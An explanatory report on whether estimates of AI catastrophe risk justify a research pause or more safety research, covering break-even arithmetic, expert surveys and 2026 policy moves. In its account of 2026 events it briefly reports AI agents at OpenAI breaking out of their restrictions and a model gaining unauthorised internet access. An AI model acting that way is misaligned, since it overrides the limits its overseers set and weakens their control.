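# Whether High Estimates of AI Risk Justify a Research Pause or Only More Safety Research

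## A research pause and a research budget as answers to the same risk

The debate over an AI research pause is about how governments and companies should respond to the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. One proposal is to stop developing more capable AI for a time, by law if companies will not do it themselves. Another is to let development continue and spend much more on safety research. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent can still disagree about whether to pause research or increase the safety budget, because they expect different benefits and drawbacks from each measure.

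### Models, compute and the catastrophe in question

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude models. To train such a model, a company runs a program that works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts itself until its output improves. This takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the industry uses "compute" to mean both the chips and the work they can do. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three uses for compute: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research (making those models less likely to do harm). A chip can serve only one of these uses at a time. In Gan's reference scenario, a company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent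 to customers and 5 percent to safety.

The risk at issue is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The term excludes lost jobs, fraud and ordinary accidents. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) describes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Someone might use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability in most fields, might itself be the danger. Jones compares the superintelligence to an alien spaceship on its way to Earth.

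Estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe do not all cover the same outcome or the same period. Jones's calculations concern extinction, while Gan's concern an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems whose goals their developers did not intend. The period matters because a 1 percent risk over ten years is much more alarming than a 1 percent risk over a century. An estimate therefore means little unless it specifies both the outcome and the period.

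### The range of responses

The mildest response is a larger safety budget. Jones argues that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk would be worthwhile in most of the cases he models. This is precautionary funding, which means committing money or compute to safety research before anyone has proven the danger, while leaving development free to continue.

A government could instead require companies to set aside a share of their compute for safety. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed minimum shares of this kind. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence. A required share would also delay a company's next model if the company took the chips from capability research.

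Pacing deliberately delays AI development by limiting how fast capabilities may grow, without stopping it entirely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their newest models to build successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

A pause goes further than a research budget because it temporarily stops the training or development of more capable models, whether voluntarily or by enforcement. It can also depend on a test, so that most development continues and stops only for models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of this kind for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

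A moratorium is a pause that a law or treaty imposes on every developer it covers. It may have a fixed length. The usual example is the 2023 open letter that requested a six-month pause, with a government moratorium if companies refused.

The strictest response is an indefinite ban. The 2026 bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had working rules, however long that took.

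| Response | Main cost | Reversal | Need for others to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger safety budget | Money, skilled researchers | Cut the budget; past spending is gone | Low: one funder can start alone |
| Required compute share | Worse service for customers, or slower capability research | Change the share | Moderate: a company bound alone loses ground |
| Pacing | Later arrival of better models | Lift the limit | High among close rivals |
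| Test-triggered pause | Testing for all, delay for models that fail | Ends when the model passes | High among close rivals, and the tests must work |
| Fixed-length moratorium | All gains from stronger models during the stop | Ends on a set date | High, across companies and countries |
| Indefinite ban | The same gains for as long as the ban lasts | New legislation | Highest: a single defector could defeat it |

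Lifting a pause does not fully undo its effects. A company that pauses for six months may find a rival ahead of it. If chip factories keep running during the pause, AI capability may jump suddenly when it ends, a problem called compute overhang. The counterargument is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, since society can resume development after a pause but not after extinction.

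The main difference between a research pause and a safety research budget is that a pause depends on others joining. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favouring a slowdown or pause if others joined in. A safety budget has no such condition, although its findings protect people only if the developers of dangerous models use them.

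### What a percentage point is worth

Comparing a research pause with a research budget requires a common unit, and expected value provides one. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10.

Governments put a monetary value on small changes in the risk of death using a figure called the value of a statistical life. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains it with a group of 100,000 people. Suppose each person says how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that reduction means one fewer expected death. If the average answer were $142, the group would together pay $14.2 million to avoid that death, without anyone having priced a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance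 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

Jones values a life at a lower, round figure of $10 million. One percent of that is $100,000, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). It can exceed a year's GDP per person because the $10 million covers all the years a person has left, while GDP measures one year's income. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the catastrophe might occur, the $100,000 is roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones then says that this must be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending, and most of the difficulty lies in that step.

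The method has limits even before then. It takes what people would pay to avoid tiny risks and scales that up to a risk of several percent that falls on everybody at once, which is a stretch. The figure puts a price on deaths, so it doesn't directly apply to a future in which people survive but have lost control. It also counts only people now alive, which suits a person-affecting view of ethics. The stakes are far larger on an impersonal view, which also counts future generations.

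### Size of the risk and size of the reduction

Whether a policy is worth adopting depends on how much it would reduce the risk. A 5 percent risk estimate indicates how bad the problem is, but not how many of those five percentage points a given policy would remove.

Write *p* for the probability of catastrophe without the measure and *q* for the probability with it. The risk reduction is Δ*p* = *p* − *q*. Let *V* be the value at stake and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure pays if

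Δ*p* × *V* > *C*

or in words, if the risk reduction times the value at stake exceeds the cost. Dividing both sides by *V* gives the break-even reduction, *C*/*V*, the smallest risk reduction at which the measure is worth its cost.

In Jones's round numbers, one percent of GDP is about $850 per person a year, or $8,500 over ten years, ignoring growth and discounting. Dividing that by $10 million gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent need only think that the spending removes about a sixtieth of it, while someone who puts it at 1 percent must think that the spending removes about a twelfth.

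If a pause cost ten times as much, to take an illustrative figure, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points to break even. The person at 1 percent would have to believe that the pause eliminates 85 percent of the danger, and would probably reject it. The person at 5 percent would have to believe that it eliminates about a sixth. A high risk estimate matters because it raises the limit on how much risk a measure can remove, so an expensive measure can be worthwhile. Whether this pause would remove a sixth of the danger is a separate question that needs its own evidence. A pause could even raise the risk, for instance by giving the lead to a more careless developer, and then no estimate of the danger, however high, would justify it.

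Jones builds the distinction into his model. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and he also tries values from none of the risk to all of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the point without equations. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster and says that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei, who runs a company that a pause would stop, also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but this does not follow from his claim that the risk depends on people's choices.

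*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates separately when society should build transformative AI and how much it should give up to make AI safe. Transformative AI here means AI that raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. Under the baseline assumptions, with a single extinction risk at the moment AI takes over, society should build it only if that risk is below 0.28 percent. That threshold applies to a choice between building and never building, not to a six-month pause. The second calculation assumes that nobody can halt development. In that case, a society facing a risk of about 1 percent should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate it. The calculation assumes this payment buys complete safety, so the paper's conclusion that the world underinvests colossally in AI safety holds only if real spending can remove a good part of the risk.

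### What a pause adds to a budget

A government can fund safety research and slow AI development at the same time, so the useful comparison is between a research budget alone and a budget with a pause. If the budget alone would reduce the probability of catastrophe to *q*₁, and both together would reduce it to *q*₂, adding the pause is justified when (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *V* exceeds the extra cost of pausing, where *V* is the value that would be lost in a catastrophe.

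The benefit of adding a pause to a research budget depends largely on safety productivity, which is how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. If funding soon removes most of the danger that can be removed, a pause would add little. But if safety research depends on slow work that more money cannot speed up, the budget will achieve less than hoped unless AI development is also delayed. Nobody has measured safety productivity for the models that matter most.

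In a preprint from November 2026, Gan tries to quantify the comparison between a research pause and a research budget. Gan models hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, as having two sources. State hazard comes from running an AI model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it is the same whether the advance is quick or slow. Slower research lets safety knowledge build up before each advance, but it also lengthens the exposure to models already running.

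In Gan's baseline scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months, lowers it to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. In either case, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

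This result appears to support budgets strongly, but it is fragile. Gan acknowledges that the probabilities come from other people's judgments. The model caps any delay at 12 months, so it cannot test a long moratorium. The preferred source of safety compute also changes with the assumptions. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of a company's compute, slowing it becomes the cheaper way to fund additional safety work, even if customers could use every chip that finishing the research would free. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier company, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

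### How the dispute reached public policy

In 2023, debate over this question took place mostly in open letters and company policies. Companies kept training models through the six-month pause that signatories of one open letter had wanted, but some wrote conditional pauses into their own rules. That year, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Meta and OpenAI published comparable promises in 2025. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes all three companies' promises back to them.

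In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. On 3 September, after a summer in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Common Dreams reported that two other House members introduced a bill for voluntary standards on AI agents the same day.

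Later that month Amodei published his first call for pacing, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported. Two former Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, urged a treaty with China, but President Trump stressed competition with China instead. A Financial Times column, which The Irish Times ran as *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, backed a slowdown but guessed that "nothing much will be done now".

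Since then the companies have changed their positions somewhat. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and Amodei asked Congress for the power to halt dangerous models. Casar replied the same night that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections, which The Business Times judged to have made some form of AI safety law more likely.

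## What surveys and forecasting panels say about AI catastrophe

Most of the figures people quote for the risk of an AI catastrophe come from surveys. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, as well as experienced forecasters and people who work on AI safety, to estimate the probability. The group medians have ranged from below 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them, so the raw numbers are a poor guide to how much the groups disagree.

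### AI researchers

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. In autumn 2023, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2,778 who replied, about 15 percent. The main question asked how likely they thought AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Both figures are based on 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question.

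Fewer than half of the respondents saw that question because the team randomly assigned each person one of three versions. The second version was about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third added a limit of 100 years to the main question. *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, gives a median of 10 percent for the version about control and 5 percent for the one with the time limit.

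The 10 percent estimate is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Respondents were randomly assigned, so the second group is unlikely to have contained more pessimists. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which led people to give higher estimates.

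Grace's team ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a report from AI Impacts, the research project Grace leads. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the main question. The three versions of the question drew 1,489 answers in total, with 51 percent of researchers giving a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent giving at least 25 percent.

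The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent in a little over a year, but opinion probably shifted only moderately. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10, and a moderate shift was enough to move it. In 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question, and in 2024 the share was 51 percent. The mean rose by only about two points.

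The 2024 answers also predate everything AI agents did in 2026. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the team used to compile its list of researchers.

A group at University College London doubts that asking scientists for probabilities is useful. Its paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), describes a survey from the summer of 2024 that instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The group invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to that question. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions. More named malicious use (10.6 percent),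 misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent).

The London survey's 3 percent is a share of researchers, while the Expert Survey's 5 or 10 percent is an estimate of probability, so the figures are not directly comparable. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may still worry most about fake news, because fake news is already here. Researchers can also be optimistic overall and still see a risk of catastrophe. In the London survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as human extinction. The London survey does show that few AI researchers treat existential risk as their first concern, which matters for how much support for a pause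 to expect from them.

### Forecasters and safety specialists

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 therefore brought subject experts together with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions. The 169 participants made estimates, argued with each other and then revised them. The median final estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, a gap that months of argument had hardly narrowed. Individual estimates ranged from below one in a million to well over a third.

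The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised that tournament, now runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In that wave, a catastrophe meant an event, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

Panellists gave separate estimates for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the estimates for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

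The difference of eight percentage points by 2100 is the closest that any of these studies comes to estimating the benefit of slower progress. It does not measure how much a pause would reduce risk, because AI in the slow scenario may advance slowly for any reason, perhaps because the technology is harder than expected. In that case, idle chips would not pile up and rivals would not keep working in secret while others wait, as could happen during a pause. The experts did say that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and that reason would apply to a pause too. The institute did not ask how many of the eight points a deliberate pause would remove.

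The two scenarios are also hard to merge into one overall estimate, because that requires a probability for each. In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to the truth. This figure is a forecast of the panel's opinions rather than the probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented it as that probability, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

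The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes, including nuclear war.

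| Study | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI authors | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Expert Survey, December 2024 | AI authors, from 1,580 analysed | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
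| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | Experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP wave 9, 2026 | Experts, assuming rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | – |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 leaders in existential-risk work | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Why the numbers differ

The outcomes in these questions differ widely in scale. The median LEAP expert gives a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10 percent chance, within five years and without added safeguards, of a somewhat larger event that causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That estimate comes from more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Journalists could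 describe either figure as a forecast of AI catastrophe, though both events fall far short of extinction.

Even the Expert Survey's question combines two outcomes, literal extinction and disempowerment. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for each, though she sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low. If that share is low, a cost-benefit calculation based on the value of a statistical life covers only a small part of what respondents fear.

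Deadlines also have a large effect on estimates. Under slow progress, the median LEAP estimate is 25 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. An estimate with no deadline, such as the Expert Survey's main one, should be higher than one that stops at 2100, but in 2023 the survey's median was 5 percent with or without a 100-year limit. Either respondents expected any catastrophe to come within 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit.

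Survey results also depend on who is asked. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began, three times the mean among AI researchers. They had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and the question they answered was slightly different. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Someone who expects AI to achieve little is less likely to make a career of it. It is hard to say whether such optimism raises or lowers the estimate of catastrophe, because most of the disasters in question require powerful AI.

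The usual objection to the Expert Survey is that most people invited to take it never reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives first-hand examples. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who expect doom. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored the email and suspects that those who answer are disproportionately junior or keen to be heard. If worried researchers reply more often than others, the results will exaggerate the field's concern.

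Grace answers part of this objection well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit in protest when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, which is hard to explain as the result of a campaign by worried people.

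Her test supports the median more than the mean. If the 10.3 percent with a particular interest had all answered 50 percent, they alone would contribute about five points to a mean of 16 but would barely affect the median. The test also can't detect sceptics who didn't respond, whether or not they had thought about the subject. But people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher estimates when they did, so their underrepresentation makes the survey understate the field's concern.

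The London survey is no better protected against this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from about 4 percent of the people they invited.

Finally, respondents differ in how well they know the arguments, and the evidence on how this affects their estimates is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little contact with the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who know them least are also the least concerned. The Expert Survey found a weaker pattern, in which people who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or it may be that only people who are already worried bother to study them. A survey taken at a single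 moment can't separate these explanations. The Persuasion Tournament is better evidence because its sceptics spent months hearing the arguments from people who believed them, and most remained sceptics.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose ten researchers give probabilities of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent, the same as in the 2023 survey. The two highest answers account for 115 of the 162 points in the total. If the highest answer were 95 percent instead of 70, the mean would rise by 2.5 points and the median would not change. Changing a low answer cannot lower the mean by as much, because no answer can be below zero.

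For a decision that rests on expected value, the mean is the better starting point. Imagine a minister who consults these ten people and has no reason to trust one more than another. For all the minister knows, there is a one in ten chance that the right figure is 70 percent, a one in ten chance that it is 45 percent, and so on down the list. Weighting each figure by its chance of being right gives

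(1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 45 + 70) / 10 = 16.2 percent

which is the mean. The median answers a different question, namely what a typical researcher believes. A minister who used it would be ignoring how worried the worried half is.

The argument depends on equal trust, and the minister may have good reasons to withhold it. High answers might come from activists or from people who typed a number without much thought. In that case the median is safer, since a few bad answers cannot move it far. There are also compromises. Forecasters sometimes convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean and convert back, which for these ten people gives about 7 percent. (The method breaks down if even one person answers zero.)

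The choice between the median and the mean affects how effective a pause must be to break even. The illustrative pause in the previous section had to lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is about a sixth of the 5 percent median but only about a twentieth of the 16.2 percent mean. Anyone who cites the median to argue against a pause, or the mean to argue for one, should explain why that is the right figure.

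Strictly speaking, the minister should average the risk reduction that each expert expects from a pause. The researcher who puts the risk at 70 percent may think the problem is hopeless and expect a pause to achieve almost nothing, while the one who puts it at 10 percent may expect a pause to remove half of the danger. Averaging their risk estimates would hide this difference. None of the surveys in the table included a question about the expected reduction.

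### More safety research or slower progress

The Expert Survey included two questions about policy, which are the best evidence available on how a large group of AI researchers sees the choice between funding and delay.

Survey respondents broadly agree on the need for more safety research but not on how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent wanted more or much more safety research, and the 2023 survey had already found wide support for giving it higher priority. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one, according to Portfolio. Support for a much slower pace grew from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024.

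If 72 percent of researchers want more safety research and 63 percent prefer the current pace or a faster one, at least 35 percent must hold both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 14 percent put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more and still do not want AI to slow down. This assumes that the people who answered each question were alike, which random assignment should roughly ensure. Many AI researchers therefore take the risk seriously and favour research over delay.

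Only about a third of respondents chose to go slower, a result made more striking because the question was about the *global* pace. Respondents did not have to worry that a slowdown in one country would let another take the lead, which is one of the main practical objections to a pause.

There are still reasons to discount these answers. Neither question mentioned downsides, and more safety research sounds as if it has none. It also means more jobs and grants for the respondents' own field, whereas slower progress would mean fewer. "Slower" could mean anything from a modest limit to a near-halt, so the 34 percent figure doesn't measure support for an enforced pause. The answers also date from December 2024.

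The technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. These results may indicate a change since Grace's survey, but they don't establish one, because the questions differed and the sample was small. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about ten points either way.

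The American public is more willing to pause AI development. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Days before the poll, several current and former Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, so public concern may have been temporarily high.

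The safety specialists at the February summit gave the highest estimates of all. When the organisers asked them to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent picked technical safety research. It came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy work. They may still think research useful, because the question was about additional resources and many at the summit thought the field was short of skilled people rather than money. But the result counts against the idea that those who fear AI most simply want a bigger research budget. One respondent wanted a pause or slowdown to be listed as a separate category and to get much more support.

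### Whether policy can rest on these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with the path of an asteroid, but no tested theory describes how an AI would come to destroy humanity. The third is subjective judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events that happen once or never, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with both a 1 percent and a 10 percent estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense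 across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

The surveys themselves provide much support for this view. In 2023, Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years. A group whose forecasts shift by decades with the wording of the question does not have a firm view of the future. In Scientific American, Dietterich similarly doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and he points out that nobody asks them to justify their predictions.

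An experiment connected with the Persuasion Tournament casts even more doubt on survey estimates. The researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages. If that effect is general, "5 percent" may be little more than a way of saying "a small chance" on a form that asks for a percentage.

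Grace doubts this. She argues that people who mean one in a million and feel obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or far more, and it would be strange if all of them meant something minuscule. As far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. These are fair points, but they don't resolve the main worry. She also cites the similar medians from four differently worded questions as a sign that the finding is robust, but all four asked for a percentage, so they show that wording makes little difference within that format and don't test the change of format made in the experiment.

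Her broader reply is that governments have to guess how large the dangers are, whether they hurry a technology along or restrict it. Without a trustworthy model, the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guess of whichever official decides. This is right as far as it goes, and it shows how the reliability argument is often misused. The lack of a reference class casts as much doubt on low estimates as on high ones, so someone who rejects 10 percent as a mere feeling has no better basis for one in a million.

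Grace also claims less for the numbers than many people who quote them. She thinks they refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they justify a serious investigation. But she regards them as rough estimates and would rather see urgent further analysis than action based on the exact figures. Her position is fairly close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor. The main disagreement is over what to do until that analysis exists, and whether a small and uncertain probability of an enormous loss should count for much, a question philosophers associate with Pascal.

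The uncertainty about risk matters more for a pause than for a safety budget. By the previous section's figures, spending 1 percent of GDP a year breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points, and a pause costing ten times as much breaks even at 0.85 points. At the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 0.38 percent, the spending must remove a little over a fifth of the risk to break even, and the pause cannot break even because it would have to remove more risk than there is. At the AI researchers' 2024 mean estimate of 18.3 percent, the spending must remove only about half a percent of the risk, and the pause less than a twentieth. The choice of survey can therefore rule out this pause regardless of how well pausing works, while the safety budget is justified at both estimates if safety research is reasonably effective.

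## How much evidence a cheap measure and a costly one need

The more a measure costs, the stronger the case for it has to be. The pause that the lowest estimates ruled out would cost $85,000 a person, about a year of American GDP, so it would have to lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points to be worthwhile. A shorter or narrower pause might cost a hundredth as much, and would then need only a hundredth of the effect.

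### The break-even sum in dollars

On the figures Jones uses, removing one percentage point of mortality risk is worth $100,000 to each American. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The rest of this example uses that total and costs chosen for illustration.

A safety budget of $10 billion breaks even at

$10 billion / $34 trillion per point ≈ 0.0003 points

or about three chances in a million. American GDP is about $29 trillion a year. A pause that cost 1 percent of one year's GDP would therefore cost $290 billion and break even at about 0.009 points, a little under one chance in 10,000. It costs 29 times as much as the budget, so it has to remove 29 times as much risk.

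These thresholds apply only if the measure is certain to work. A measure with a one-in-ten chance of working must remove ten times as much risk when it does.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Break-even reduction | Reduction needed if the chance of success is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | $10 billion | 0.0003 points | 0.003 points |
| Pause, direct cost only | 1% of one year's GDP | 0.009 points | 0.09 points |
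| Pause, with 30 years of lost growth | 31% of one year's GDP | 0.26 points | 2.6 points |
| The expensive pause above | One year's GDP | 0.85 points | 8.5 points |

The third row adds the benefits of AI that a pause would delay. Suppose stronger AI would raise economic growth by one percentage point a year, and a pause delays this by a year. The economy would then be about 1 percent smaller in every later year than without the pause. Over 30 years, ignoring discounting and other growth, the loss adds up to 30 percent of a year's GDP. That is thirty times the direct cost, and it wouldn't appear in any government's accounts. New medicines would also arrive later, and people they could have saved would die.

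The sum also leaves out the possibility that a pause backfires. Suppose a pause has a 30 percent chance of lowering the risk by half a point and a 20 percent chance of raising it by half a point, perhaps because a careless rival takes the lead. The expected reduction is

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

which is worth $1.7 trillion. That easily covers the direct cost of $290 billion, but not the $9 trillion cost once lost growth is included. If the chance of backfiring rises to 30 percent, the expected reduction falls to zero and the pause isn't worth having even if it's free. Safety research can backfire too, because methods that make models more obedient also make them more useful, which attracts investment in stronger ones. The same test applies to both measures, but a pause has more ways to fail it.

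### Evidence of danger and evidence that a measure works

People who ask for evidence may want evidence that advanced AI is dangerous, or that a particular measure would reduce the danger. Opponents of regulation mostly want the first kind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed new rules until people understood how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

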